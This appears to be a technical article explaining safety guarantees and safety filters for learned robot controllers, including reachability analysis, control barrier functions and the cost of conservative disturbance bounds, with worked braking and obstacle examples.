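# Safety guarantees for learned controllers: conservative constraints and partly known environments

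## What a safety guarantee for a controller says

A controller, also called a feedback law or policy, is a rule that maps the current state of a machine, or a sensor reading, to a control input such as a steering angle or motor torque. Engineers used to derive such rules from physical models, but many now fit a neural network or another flexible function to data. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) credits deep reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and reward, with extending control to complex systems with many variables. It adds that purely data-driven models often do not meet strict safety requirements.

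A safety guarantee for a controller is a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, the machine will not enter a stated set of failures. The engineer first lists the conditions, such as a range of weather, terrain and behaviour by others nearby, which form the operational design domain. The proof then rules out one class of failure within that domain. Outside it, the machine may still avoid an accident, but the proof does not apply. Critics sometimes object that such guarantees set an impossible standard by aiming at absolute safety, which *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) calls a misreading.

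### The system and its failures

The usual model describes motion in discrete steps:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k))

The state x is the list of variables needed to predict what happens next, such as the position and speed of a robot and of the things around it. The control input u is whatever the controller can adjust within the limits of its actuators. The disturbance d is everything else, including wind, motor wear, and errors in f. For a worst-case guarantee, the designer picks a disturbance set D and assumes that d always lies inside it.

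The guarantee depends heavily on the choice of f and D. Hsu and colleagues note that some pair of f and D fits any recorded history. In the extreme case, the model is x(k+1) = d(k) and D is the whole state space, so the machine may jump to any state at any step. No controller is safe under this model, even though the model can never be wrong.

The failure set F contains the states that must never occur, such as a collision or a drone on the ground. Safety means that the state x(k) stays outside F at every step k, with no time limit, because a mission usually lasts longer than the controller can plan ahead.

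### Why a state without a collision can be unsafe

A drone flying towards a wall too fast to turn or stop will crash, even though it has not hit anything yet. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "potential collision states" for conditions like this, in which some course of the disturbance leads to failure whatever the controller does. Checking that the present state lies outside F therefore does not prove that the controller can avoid failure later, and nobody can check an infinite future step by step.

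Invariance gets around this. Suppose that a set of states Ω and a policy π satisfy

f(x, π(x), d) ∈ Ω for every x in Ω and every d in D.

A machine that starts in Ω and follows π is still in Ω after one step. The same condition applies at every later step, so the machine never leaves Ω. If Ω also contains no failure state, the machine never fails, and Ω is called a safe set.

A safe set is easy to find, but designers want a large one. A robot at rest in a static room can avoid collisions by never moving, but then it is of little use. Hsu and colleagues also recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge into moderately busy traffic. The union of two safe sets is also a safe set, so there is a largest one, called the maximal safe set and written Ω*. It contains every state from which the controller can still avoid failure. Methods that cannot find Ω* certify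 a smaller set and therefore forbid some safe behaviour, which is called conservatism.

### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

A worst-case guarantee, also called a robust one, covers every sequence of disturbances that D allows. A probabilistic guarantee starts from a probability distribution over disturbances and limits the chance of ever failing to some small number δ:

P(x(k) ∉ F for all k ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

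When δ is zero and the distribution can produce every disturbance in D, the two requirements are the same. When δ is above zero, catastrophic failures can happen even if every assumption holds. Hsu and colleagues find this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional bump does little harm. They are wary of it for driving, because many dangerous events are so rare that a statistical assessment can miss them.

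The period that δ covers matters as much as the size of δ. Some methods limit the probability of failure at each step instead of over the whole run. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so a limit of one in a million per decision still allows up to a 3.6% chance of failure within the hour.

Other formulations give weaker guarantees. In reinforcement learning it is common to cap the expected total cost of violations, which is an average over many runs. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that such a cap allows a rare catastrophe on an individual run as long as the average stays low. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) bound a filter's average error rate over a long run but do not certify that the controller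 it falls back on is safe. All these results use the word "safe", so a reader has to check which quantity each proof bounds.

### A braking example

A car drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle g metres ahead. If it brakes with constant deceleration b, it stops after v²/(2b) metres. At a speed of 10 m/s and a deceleration of 5 m/s², it needs 10 m to stop. If the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², because the road is wet or the pads have worn, it needs 16.7 m.

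The safe states for a given b are those with v² ≤ 2bg. This set is invariant under full braking because v² and 2bg both fall by 2b for every metre the car travels, so the inequality holds until the car stops. Hess and colleagues use the same system with b = 5 m/s² and derive the curve v² = 2bg as the exact boundary of the maximal safe set.

Now suppose the designer knows only that full braking yields between 3 and 5 m/s². A worst-case guarantee has to assume 3 m/s². With a gap of 12 m, the car may drive at no more than √(2 · 3 · 12) = 8.5 m/s. On a good road, where braking yields 5 m/s², the car could safely drive at up to √(2 · 5 · 12) = 11.0 m/s, so the rule forbids safe speeds between 8.5 and 11.0 m/s. On that road, a car braking from 8.5 m/s stops after 7.2 m and leaves 4.8 m of the gap unused.

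Real controllers must also allow for the distance travelled between decisions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a rule for a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. The train may accelerate only if it could do so for one full control cycle and still brake in time. For a car at constant speed with a control cycle of 0.1 seconds, a similar allowance lowers the limit from 8.5 m/s to 8.2 m/s.

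### The perfect safety filter

A safety filter is a runtime check that sits between the nominal controller, which pursues the task and has no safety guarantee of its own, and the actuators. It passes the proposed input when that input is safe and changes it otherwise. Hsu and colleagues prove a proposition about the best filter that could exist. For each state x, let Uₛ(x) be the inputs that keep the next state inside Ω* under every disturbance in D. Then there is a filter φ such that:

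- φ(x, u) lies in Uₛ(x) whenever Uₛ(x) is not empty;
- φ(x, u) = u whenever u already lies in Uₛ(x);
- the filtered system, started inside Ω*, never enters the failure set, whatever the nominal controller proposes.

The second part of the proposition is that finding the best controller subject to the safety requirement gives the same task performance as finding the best controller with no safety requirement and running it through φ. An input outside Uₛ(x) may push the system out of Ω*, and from there, by the definition of Ω*, the worst disturbance can force a failure. A safe controller never uses such inputs, so the filter leaves it unchanged, and the best safe controller remains available. Every filtered controller is also safe, so none can outperform the best safe controller. One team can therefore build the filter without knowing the task while another trains the controller without worrying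 about safety.

Oh and colleagues extend the result to reinforcement learning. They prove that if training uses a perfect filter from the start, the system stays in Ω* throughout, an algorithm that normally converges still does, and a policy within ε of the best filtered return is also within ε of the best safe return. They assume that training starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the dynamics nor the filter changes over time.

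Their simulated tests had to use approximate filters. On two tasks with a small wheeled robot, a filter that simulated a learned backup controller ahead of time allowed no violations across five random seeds. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some, but fewer than two unfiltered baselines did. With both filters, final task performance matched or exceeded that of the baselines. These results are good evidence for training with a filter, but weaker evidence about the theorem, because the experiments could not meet its central assumption.

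The separation of safety from performance has three limits. First, the filter needs Ω*, which, according to Hsu and colleagues, standard numerical methods can compute only for systems of up to about six continuous variables. Second, a nominal controller that doesn't account for the filter may keep pushing against the boundary, making the control input chatter. Third, the filter is perfect only relative to D. If D contains a braking strength of 3 m/s², even a perfect filter holds the car to 8.5 m/s on a dry road, and the designer can recover the lost speed only by learning more about the brakes.

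### Two kinds of ignorance

The range from 3 to 5 m/s² reflects uncertainty about the car's own dynamics. The 12 m gap may also reflect uncertainty about the road ahead. It could be the measured distance to a wall, or only the length of road that the sensors have shown to be clear, with nothing known beyond it.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) gives a standard treatment of unknown dynamics. It combines a known model with an unknown term that depends on the state and captures effects such as aerodynamics or manufacturing tolerances. The residual dynamics are the difference between how a system moves and how its nominal model predicts it will move. A machine learns about them by moving and comparing the outcome with the prediction. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025)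 illustrates the benefit with a drone in a cluttered space. As the drone learns its dynamics, the spread of predicted positions shrinks and its plans become less conservative.

Unknown surroundings need a different approach. Designers know a machine's actuator limits in advance, but, as Hess and colleagues point out, the machine generally perceives obstacles only during operation. One option is to assume the worst and treat all unseen space as a possible collision. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot with known dynamics stays safe in a static, unmapped environment if it can always brake to a stop inside the space it has confirmed as free. The proof assumes that the sensors never mark an occupied spot as free.

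The two kinds of knowledge also rest on different evidence. In a static world, confirmed free space stays free, so the map only grows. Measurements of the dynamics come from states the machine has visited, and extending them to other states requires an assumption, typically that the unknown effect varies smoothly. Moving obstacles and other drivers fit neither description neatly, because seeing them once does not establish where they will be next.

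### Measuring conservatism

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) defines one filter as at least as conservative as another if, whatever the nominal controller proposes, the first never leaves a smaller safety margin than the second. This definition ranks some pairs of filters but does not measure how much more conservative one is than the other. Researchers use several measures for that, which do not always agree.

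The most direct measure is the size of the certified set, ideally as a share of Ω*. In the braking example, over any range of gaps, the worst-case rule certifies 77% (the square root of 3/5) of the combinations of gap and speed that are safe on a good road. This measure does not depend on the nominal controller, but expressing it as a share requires computing Ω*.

A second measure is the share of time in which the filter intervenes, or the size of its corrections. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) reports about 50% less intervention effort than a conventional filter over 100 collision-avoidance tests. Such figures can mislead because an unsafe nominal controller triggers many interventions even from a perfect filter. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) counts only the safe actions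 that a filter refuses, which isolates needless interventions but requires knowing afterwards which actions were safe. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) makes a related idea a design requirement by letting the filter override an input only if a randomly sampled continuation would be safe with probability at most ε.

Filters with the same certified set can still intervene at different times. In an example from Hess and colleagues, a car approaches an obstacle at 6 m/s and its nominal controller never brakes. One filter applies full braking when the car reaches the edge of the maximal safe set, 3.6 m before the obstacle. A filter based on a control barrier function, which limits how fast the safety margin may shrink, uses the same set but starts braking at 6.6 m, and more gently. The second filter is more conservative in the sense that it intervenes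 earlier, though many passengers would prefer it.

A third measure is the distance a system keeps from obstacles, which is easy to record on real hardware. *AnySafe* (2025) compares two calibration levels for a robot that sweeps objects across a surface. The stricter level makes the filter act earlier and keeps the system further from failure.

Task completion and the time taken are the measures closest to what a user cares about. Borquez and Fisac tested a learned racing controller in simulation on tracks with sharper corners than it had trained on. Without a filter, it crashed in 45 of 60 laps. With either a permissive or a cautious filter, it completed all 60, taking 30.4 seconds a lap with the permissive filter and 31.4 with the cautious one. In this test, the extra caution made laps about 3% slower without preventing any more crashes, because both filters had the correct tyre friction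 in their models.

### Caution in advance or knowledge in operation

Borquez and Fisac then lowered the friction from 1.05 to 0.6 without changing the filters' models. With the permissive filter, the vehicle crashed in 10 of 60 laps and ran out of time in 2. With the cautious filter, it still completed all 60. These are preliminary simulations of one vehicle, but they show why it is hard to judge conservatism using only the filter's model, because margin that is unnecessary while the model's assumptions hold can prevent a crash when they fail.

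Fisac and colleagues describe a trade-off in setting bounds on model error. Generous bounds shrink the safe set and restrict what the learned controller may do, while tight bounds may miss what the real system does, in which case the guarantee may not apply. Designers who work out a guarantee before deployment are pushed towards generous bounds because it has to cover every condition they allow for. Updating the model during operation could ease this trade-off, but Feng and colleagues observe that methods which analyse safety at run time mostly look only a limited time ahead and give up precision or generality for speed. Preparing a separate safety analysis in advance for every model the machine might learn multiplies an already heavy computation.

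Updated guarantees are also limited by the evidence behind them. A car that has measured a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² on dry asphalt can raise its speed limit for a 12 m gap from 8.5 to 11.0 m/s. If the next stretch is wet and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², a car travelling at the new limit will hit an obstacle 12 m ahead at 6.9 m/s.

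## Computing safe sets before deployment

The speed limit in the braking example came from a formula, v² = 2bg, because the car has two variables and one obvious emergency manoeuvre. Most machines have more variables and no obvious best manoeuvre, so designers need a general way to construct a safe set from the model f, the disturbance set D and the failure set F. Two methods are widely used. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the maximal safe set numerically, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of variables. With a control barrier function, the designer proposes a set and then must show that some available input always keeps the system inside it.

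Both methods usually describe motion in continuous time, ẋ = f(x, u, d), where the dot denotes a rate of change.

### Reachability as a game

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats control as a game between two players. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. One player steers the first aircraft and tries to keep that distance, while the other steers the second aircraft and tries to get closer. For a single machine, the opposing player is the disturbance.

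The outcome of this game is a yes or a no, which is awkward to compute, so the method replaces it with a number. Let ℓ(x) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest failure, that is negative inside F. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller does its best against the worst disturbance:

V(x) = max over u, min over d, of the lowest ℓ(x(t)) for t ≥ 0

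The maximal safe set Ω* contains the states where V(x) ≥ 0. V(x) must use the lowest margin over the whole run, because a car could pass on its final margin alone even after driving through an obstacle and out the other side.

The order in which the control input and disturbance are chosen also matters. Bansal and colleagues let the disturbance respond instantly to the control input but not anticipate future inputs. Real wind does not react to steering, but this assumption covers the case where the wind happens to be the worst one in D for the inputs the controller chose.

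For the braking car, the margin is the gap g. With the worst-case deceleration of 3 m/s², V = g − v²/6. At 6 m/s and a gap of 12 m, V is 6 m, which is the gap that will remain after a stop with poor brakes. At 8.5 m/s and the same gap, V is roughly zero.

### Solving for the value function

The computation works backwards in time. It starts with V = ℓ, the margin at this moment, and then repeatedly looks one short step Δt further ahead:

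V_new(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_d V_old(x + Δt · f(x, u, d)) }

Each pass extends the horizon by Δt, and the computation can stop once the values no longer change. As Δt shrinks to zero, the final V satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi variational inequality:

0 = min{ ℓ(x) − V(x), max_u min_d ∇V(x) · f(x, u, d) }

Here ∇V is the list of slopes of V along each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. Both terms must be nonnegative, and at least one must be zero. If ℓ(x) = V(x), the present moment is the most dangerous one. Otherwise the most dangerous moment comes later, and the best control against the worst disturbance holds V constant.

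In the car example, g and v²/6 both fall at the rate v under full braking at 3 m/s², so V does not change. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s², V rises at the rate 2v/3, because the car stops in less space than in the worst case.

V can have kinks where no slope exists, so the theory uses a weaker notion of solution, called a viscosity solution. With an infinite horizon, the inequality can also have several solutions, so software tends to use a long finite horizon or a discount factor. A horizon that is too short makes V overestimate safety, because failures just after the horizon ends are not counted.

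Once V is known, the filter is simple. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, give it as a switch:

- apply the nominal input while V(x) > ε;
- otherwise apply the input that achieves the maximum in the inequality above.

With an exact V and ε = 0, this filter is the least restrictive possible, because it acts only at the boundary of Ω*. A small positive ε leaves room for numerical error. The filter must also hold the safe input for a short time after each switch, or it might switch infinitely often in a finite period. Short holds make the input chatter, and long ones override the nominal controller for longer than necessary.

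### The cost of a grid

Standard software stores V at the points of a grid and estimates its slopes from neighbouring points. With 100 points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10⁴ points, one with four needs 10⁸ and one with six needs 10¹². At four bytes per value, one copy of V takes 400 megabytes for four variables and four terabytes for six.

Faster hardware shifts the limit only a little. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors, run on one workstation card with 20 gigabytes of memory. It solved a four-dimensional pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per dimension, and in 0.22 seconds with 51. That is fast enough to recompute the safe set of a small system while it operates. But 31 points over 30 metres are a metre apart, and making the grid 1.6 times finer in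 each dimension took about 14 times as long. Weekly and Bayen state that the exponential growth with the number of dimensions remains.

Choosing better variables can reduce computing time more than using a faster processor. Two vehicles moving in a plane have six variables, two position coordinates and a heading for each vehicle. If only their relative position and heading matter, three variables are enough. The same solver handles a standard problem of this kind in 9 milliseconds with 51 points per dimension. Bansal and colleagues describe methods that split some larger systems into several small computations. Neural networks can approximate V without a grid, but the network then needs to be checked.

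Numerical details also affect which states count as safe. On the four-dimensional problem, Weekly and Bayen's solver at first produced an unsafe set 7.1 to 7.5% smaller than that of an established software library. The two programs treated the edge of the grid differently and applied different amounts of artificial smoothing. When the researchers matched both settings, the results agreed to within 0.6%. Because a smaller unsafe set leaves more states certified as safe, anyone using a coarse grid should allow for errors of this size when choosing ε.

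### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function does not need a grid. The designer writes down a smooth function h(x) that is nonnegative on a proposed safe set and negative outside it. Nagumo's theorem, from 1942, gives the test for invariance. If ∇h is not zero on the boundary, the system stays in the set if and only if ḣ ≥ 0 at every boundary point. This means the velocity there must point inwards or along the boundary. Wabersich and colleagues note that the theorem has no general counterpart in discrete time, where a single step can jump across the boundary.

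Nagumo's condition leaves the interior free, so a controller may race towards the boundary and then have to change course at once. Control barrier functions extend the condition inwards. They require that at every state in the set some permitted input u satisfies

∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The usual choice is α(h) = γh with a positive gain γ. Then h can never fall faster than h(0)e^(−γt), and it does not reach zero in finite time. The limit is loose far from the boundary and tightens on approach. Outside the set h is negative, so the same condition makes it rise and brings a displaced system back. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) compares these functions to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles at a target.

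At each control step, the filter looks for the permitted input closest to the nominal one:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) and u ∈ U

U is the set of inputs that the actuators can deliver. For many machines the dynamics have the form f₀(x) + G(x)u, in which the input enters linearly. The problem is then a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrates the approach on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. With a single constraint and no actuator limits, no solver is necessary. If the nominal input violates the inequality, the filter adds just enough correction, in the direction that raises h, to satisfy it.

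The car from Hess and colleagues, with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², shows the filter at work. They use h = g − v²/10 and γ = 2, which limits the acceleration a to

a ≤ −5 + 10h/v

At 6 m/s, a coasting car reaches this limit when h falls to 3 m, so this filter brakes earlier than one that waits for the boundary. The required braking then grows as h shrinks, but stays below 5 m/s² because h remains positive.

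### Constraints on position and limits on input

Setting the barrier h equal to the distance g, the obvious choice for avoiding a collision, does not work directly because ḣ = −v does not contain the braking input. The quadratic program therefore has nothing to adjust. The brakes change v, so the input first appears in the second derivative of h. Control engineers say that such a constraint has relative degree two.

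High-order barrier functions deal with this by adding a second barrier that includes the rate of change:

h₂ = ḣ + γ₁h, with the requirement ḣ₂ ≥ −γ₂h₂

*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) notes that when the requirement holds with equality, h behaves like an overdamped spring and settles towards zero without oscillating. For constraints of higher degree, the designer repeats the step until the input appears.

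For the car, h₂ = γ₁g − v. If u is now the braking deceleration, the requirement becomes

u ≥ (γ₁ + γ₂)v − γ₁γ₂g

*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) proves invariance only for the set of states where both h and h₂ are nonnegative, not for the original set. With γ₁ = 1 per second, a car travelling at 8.5 m/s with a gap of 8 m is outside this smaller set, even though good brakes could stop it in 7.2 m.

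Limits on the input cause a more serious problem. At the edge of the set, where v = γ₁g, the required braking is γ₁v. With γ₁ = 1 and a speed of 10 m/s, this is 10 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. No input satisfies both the barrier condition and the actuator limit, so the quadratic program is infeasible. Yet the gap is still 10 m, exactly enough for the car to stop under full braking.

Lowering γ₁ to 0.5 makes the program feasible at speeds up to 10 m/s, but at that speed the car must then keep a gap of 20 m, twice its stopping distance. At 5 m/s it must keep 10 m, although it could stop in 2.5 m. Xiao and Belta similarly propose penalising the functions α to reduce the conflict with control limits. The car example shows that such a remedy can require unnecessarily large gaps, because one fixed gain has to suit every speed.

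For some systems, no choice of α functions turns a candidate into a valid high-order barrier. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives a second-order example in which the input has no effect on the barrier wherever one state variable is zero.

The barrier based on the braking curve, h = g − v²/10, avoids both difficulties. It depends on speed, so braking appears in its first derivative, and braking at 5 m/s² is always enough to satisfy its condition. But writing it down requires knowing the best emergency manoeuvre in advance.

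### Value functions as barriers

An exact value function V is a barrier function for the maximal safe set Ω*, except at its kinks, where its slope is undefined. Elsewhere in Ω*, the best input can keep V from falling at all. This is stricter than a barrier condition, which lets the barrier function h fall at a limited rate. For the car with known brakes, V is the same function as the barrier used by Hess and colleagues.

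The two functions differ mainly in how people obtain them and what their values mean. Reachability derives V from the failure set, and the size of V is a future clearance from that set. Any method can produce a barrier function h, and its scale is partly arbitrary because the proof depends only on the set where h ≥ 0 and the condition on ḣ.

*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) combines reachability analysis with control barrier functions. It adds a term γV to ∇V · f in the variational inequality, which lets the value fall at a limited rate inside the safe set. The resulting function keeps the safety guarantee of reachability and supports a quadratic program that is robust to bounded disturbances, but computing it still requires a grid.

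Designers who don't compute a safe set usually pick a convenient shape for it, which is usually too small. Wabersich and colleagues show this with an inverted pendulum, a 2 kg mass on a 1 m rod that must stay within 0.3 radians of upright and turn no faster than 0.6 radians per second. The motor can apply at most 3 newton-metres of torque, but gravity exerts about 5.9 at 0.3 radians, so a pendulum at rest there will fall whatever the motor does.

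The reachability computation used a grid of 101 by 201 points and took about a minute on a laptop. For the barrier, the researchers chose an ellipse and tuned it to satisfy the limits. The ellipse covers about 19% of the permitted rectangle of angles and speeds. A linear approximation of the pendulum puts the maximal safe set at about 49% of the rectangle, so the ellipse covers roughly two-fifths of that set. The maximal set is a slanted band, and an ellipse inside it cannot reach the corners. However, the barrier filter removed the chattering that remained with the reachability filter.

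A computer can search for better shapes. Sum-of-squares programming searches for a polynomial h that provably meets the condition, but Hess and colleagues note that it typically requires polynomial dynamics in which the input appears linearly. Other researchers use reachability to refine a hand-made barrier, but this brings back reachability's computational limits.

Even a barrier with a large safe set can lead to poor decisions over time, because the quadratic program minimises the correction only at the present instant. Wabersich and colleagues also computed an ideal filter that was given every future nominal input. The nominal controller pushed the pendulum hard in alternating directions for six seconds. The ideal filter intervened early and left every input unchanged from 1.8 seconds on. No real filter has this information, but the comparison shows that a small correction now can make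 larger ones necessary later.

### The price of a robust margin

So far the barrier conditions have assumed that the model is exact. To cover a disturbance, the designer requires the inequality to hold for the worst d in D. A robot approaching a wall shows what this costs. Let x be its distance from the wall, u its commanded velocity and d an unknown drift of at most D metres per second:

ẋ = u + d, |d| ≤ D

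With h = x and gain γ, the filter must ensure u + d ≥ −γx for every permitted drift. The worst drift is −D, towards the wall, so the condition is

u ≥ −γx + D

Suppose the nominal controller keeps driving the robot toward the wall. The filter then holds u at −γx + D. If there is no drift, the robot slows down and settles where this velocity is zero, at x = D/γ. With D = 0.5 m/s and γ = 1 per second, it stops half a metre from the wall and can come no closer. If it starts 0.2 m from the wall, the filter makes it back away, initially at 0.3 m/s.

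More generally, under a steady drift d the robot settles at (D + d)/γ. For γ = 1:

| Assumed bound D (m/s) | Actual drift (m/s) | Final distance from wall (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 (collision) |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 (collision) |

Cutting D from 0.5 to 0.1 recovers 0.4 m of usable space, but if D should have stayed at 0.5, the system can cross the safety boundary by the same 0.4 m. The filter in the last row has no margin, but the distance it can cross the boundary is still limited because the barrier condition pushes the system back once x is negative. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues study this kind of robustness to errors in the dynamics in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016).

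The certified set in this example is every x ≥ 0, provided the robot can command a speed greater than D, so measuring the size of the set would show no conservatism. The conservatism appears only in the robot's behaviour. A switching filter based on reachability would avoid it by acting only at the wall, but would then abruptly reverse the commanded velocity.

A higher gain also lets the robot stop closer to the wall, at 0.1 m with γ = 5 and D = 0.5. However, the filter then permits an approach at 4.5 m/s when the wall is 1 m away, and a robot with significant momentum may not be able to brake in time. A digital controller that updates every T seconds also needs γT ≤ 1 to keep the guarantee in this example. Beyond these limits, the designer has to describe the disturbance more accurately to shorten the distance further.

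### Bounding the total disturbance

A limit on the disturbance at each instant describes a gust poorly, because D has to cover the peak and the safety proof then has to hold even if the peak lasts forever. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) instead puts the limit on the total disturbance over time. The designer chooses an effort rate, such as |d|, and assumes that the accumulated effort stays below a budget E.

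The least-effort adversarial potential J(x) is the smallest total effort needed for a disturbance to drive the system from state x to failure under a fixed fallback controller. If J(x) ≥ E, where E is the disturbance's effort budget, no disturbance within that budget can cause a failure under the fallback. A filter can therefore pass the nominal input while J(x) > E and switch to the fallback otherwise.

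To prove this, suppose the filtered system starts with J ≥ E and still fails. J is zero at failure, so if J is continuous, there was a last moment when it equalled E. The fallback was in control from then on, and the disturbance caused a failure with less than E of effort, which contradicts the definition of J.

If the fallback for the robot at the wall is to stand still, a disturbance must push the robot the whole distance to the wall, so J(x) = x. A gust of 5 m/s that lasts 0.05 seconds moves the robot 0.25 m. To cover this gust, a bound at each instant needs D = 5, and with γ = 1 the robot stops 5 m from the wall. A total budget of 0.3 m also covers the gust and lets the robot come within 0.3 m of the wall. But the budget has to last for the whole run, and a steady drift of 0.1 m/s uses it up in three seconds. The budget approach therefore suits brief, strong disturbances much better than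 constant wind.

So and colleagues also derive a quadratic program that keeps J above the remaining budget, but it requires measuring how much effort the disturbance has already used. Their experiments use the switching filter, combined with an ordinary barrier program that smooths its interventions. For robots too complex for an exact solution, they approximate J with reinforcement learning. They train an adversary to cause failures with as little effort as possible and a fallback to make failures require as much effort as possible. The theorems apply to the exact J and do not automatically extend to the learned one.

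In simulation, the researchers compared LEAP-CBF with learned reachability filters and hand-made barriers, each with and without a disturbance bound. They ran 200 random seeds for each of 40 combinations of gain and margin. In one task, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s crossed a crowd of five agents moving at 0.9 m/s, some of which received a brief push towards it. A reachability filter with a small assumed bound gave too little protection, and one with a large bound held the robot back. LEAP-CBF gave a better trade-off between avoiding collisions and finishing the task than the filter did with any bound they tried.

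LEAP-CBF also did best with persistent steering noise and with delayed actuators on six robots swapping places. In the steering noise test, it reached the goal soonest among filter settings that were at least 95% safe. These results are encouraging, but the theory supports them less directly, since neither noise nor delay naturally comes with a fixed total budget. On hardware, a four-legged robot walked between four waypoints while a small drone repeatedly turned towards it. LEAP-CBF had the highest safety rate and brought the robot closest to the last waypoint within 30 seconds, ahead of the reachability filter with a disturbance bound.

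### When a filter stops the robot from arriving

A filter can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from reaching its target. For example, a robot might head straight for a target behind a round obstacle. At the obstacle's edge, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points inwards. If the robot is exactly opposite the target, that is all of its velocity, so it stops. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) drew attention to the worst case, in which the stopping point also attracts robots that start nearby.

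Whether a small sideways nudge frees a robot stuck behind an obstacle depends on the nominal controller. Suppose the obstacle has a radius of 1 m and its centre is 2 m from the target. If the controller pulls equally hard in all directions, the robot slides round the obstacle after the nudge. If it pulls towards the centre line more than three times as strongly as it pulls forwards, the sideways displacement shrinks to zero and the robot stays stuck.

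*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres et al., 2026) tunes the controller and the filter together. It adjusts the nominal gains, the slope of α and the weights that the quadratic program places on different corrections. Training simulates the filtered system from 512 random starting points at a time and penalises distance from the target, both along the way and at the end. A constraint on every update ensures that the nominal controller would still reach the target without the filter.

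They tested the method on a point robot in the plane whose velocity the controller sets directly:

| Safe region | Unwanted stopping points before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disk | Two, one of them attracting | None observed |
| Outside one round obstacle | One, attracting | One, not attracting |
| Between five elliptical obstacles in a box | Four, three of them attracting | Some, none attracting |

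With a single round obstacle, one stopping point is the best possible result, because it is theoretically impossible for linear controllers of this kind to have none. After training, all sampled paths in the three tests reached the target without leaving the safe region.

To keep training fast with several obstacles, Chen and colleagues merge the barriers into one smooth function. This function lies below the smallest of the M barriers by up to ln(M)/β, where β sets the sharpness of the approximation. With their β = 5, the five ellipses alone could produce a gap of up to 0.32. A gap that large is equivalent to enlarging an ellipse by about 15%, but it occurs only where all five barriers are equally close to violation.

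The tests do not include momentum, disturbances or actuator limits, and the guarantee that the nominal controller stays stable during training applies only to linear systems. The method also loses some of the separation between filter and controller that makes filters attractive, because the team tuning the filter must also be able to change the controller.

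## Filters that check a backup manoeuvre at run time

A reachability computation classifies every state on its grid, although a machine will visit only a few of them. A filter that needs less computation checks only the state the machine is about to reach. It simulates a simple trusted controller, such as full braking, from that state and accepts the nominal input only if the simulation ends somewhere safe. The computation needed for one simulation does not grow exponentially with the number of variables, so these filters can run on machines that are far too complex for a grid.

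### Four filters in one notation

The designer supplies a backup controller π_b and a small safe set Ω₀. Once the system is in Ω₀, π_b keeps it there indefinitely. For a car, π_b can be full braking, and Ω₀ can be the set of states in which the car is stationary and clear of obstacles.

A candidate path starts at the present state x and follows the nominal controller π_nom for T_S seconds, then the backup π_b for T_B seconds. The path is valid if it never enters the failure set F and ends in Ω₀. The recoverable set R contains every state from which the path is valid with T_S = 0, when the backup takes over at once. For a car with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², R is the set v² ≤ 10g, provided that T_B is long enough for the whole stop. With T_B = 1 s, R excludes every speed above 5 m/s, however large the gap g.

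| Filter | What it computes at each update | What it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | Whether the path with one fixed, short T_S is valid | The nominal input or the backup input |
| Backup barrier function | The inputs that keep the state in R | The one closest to the nominal input |
| gatekeeper | The latest valid T_S within a search horizon T_H | The nominal input until T_S, then the backup input |
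| Predictive safety filter | A whole sequence of inputs ending in Ω₀ | The first input of the sequence |

### Why a finite simulation is enough

Suppose for now that the simulation is exact. Then R is a safe set. If x is in R and the backup runs for s seconds, the rest of the simulated path avoids F and reaches Ω₀ after another T_B − s seconds. The backup then keeps the system in Ω₀ for the remaining s seconds, so the new state is also in R.

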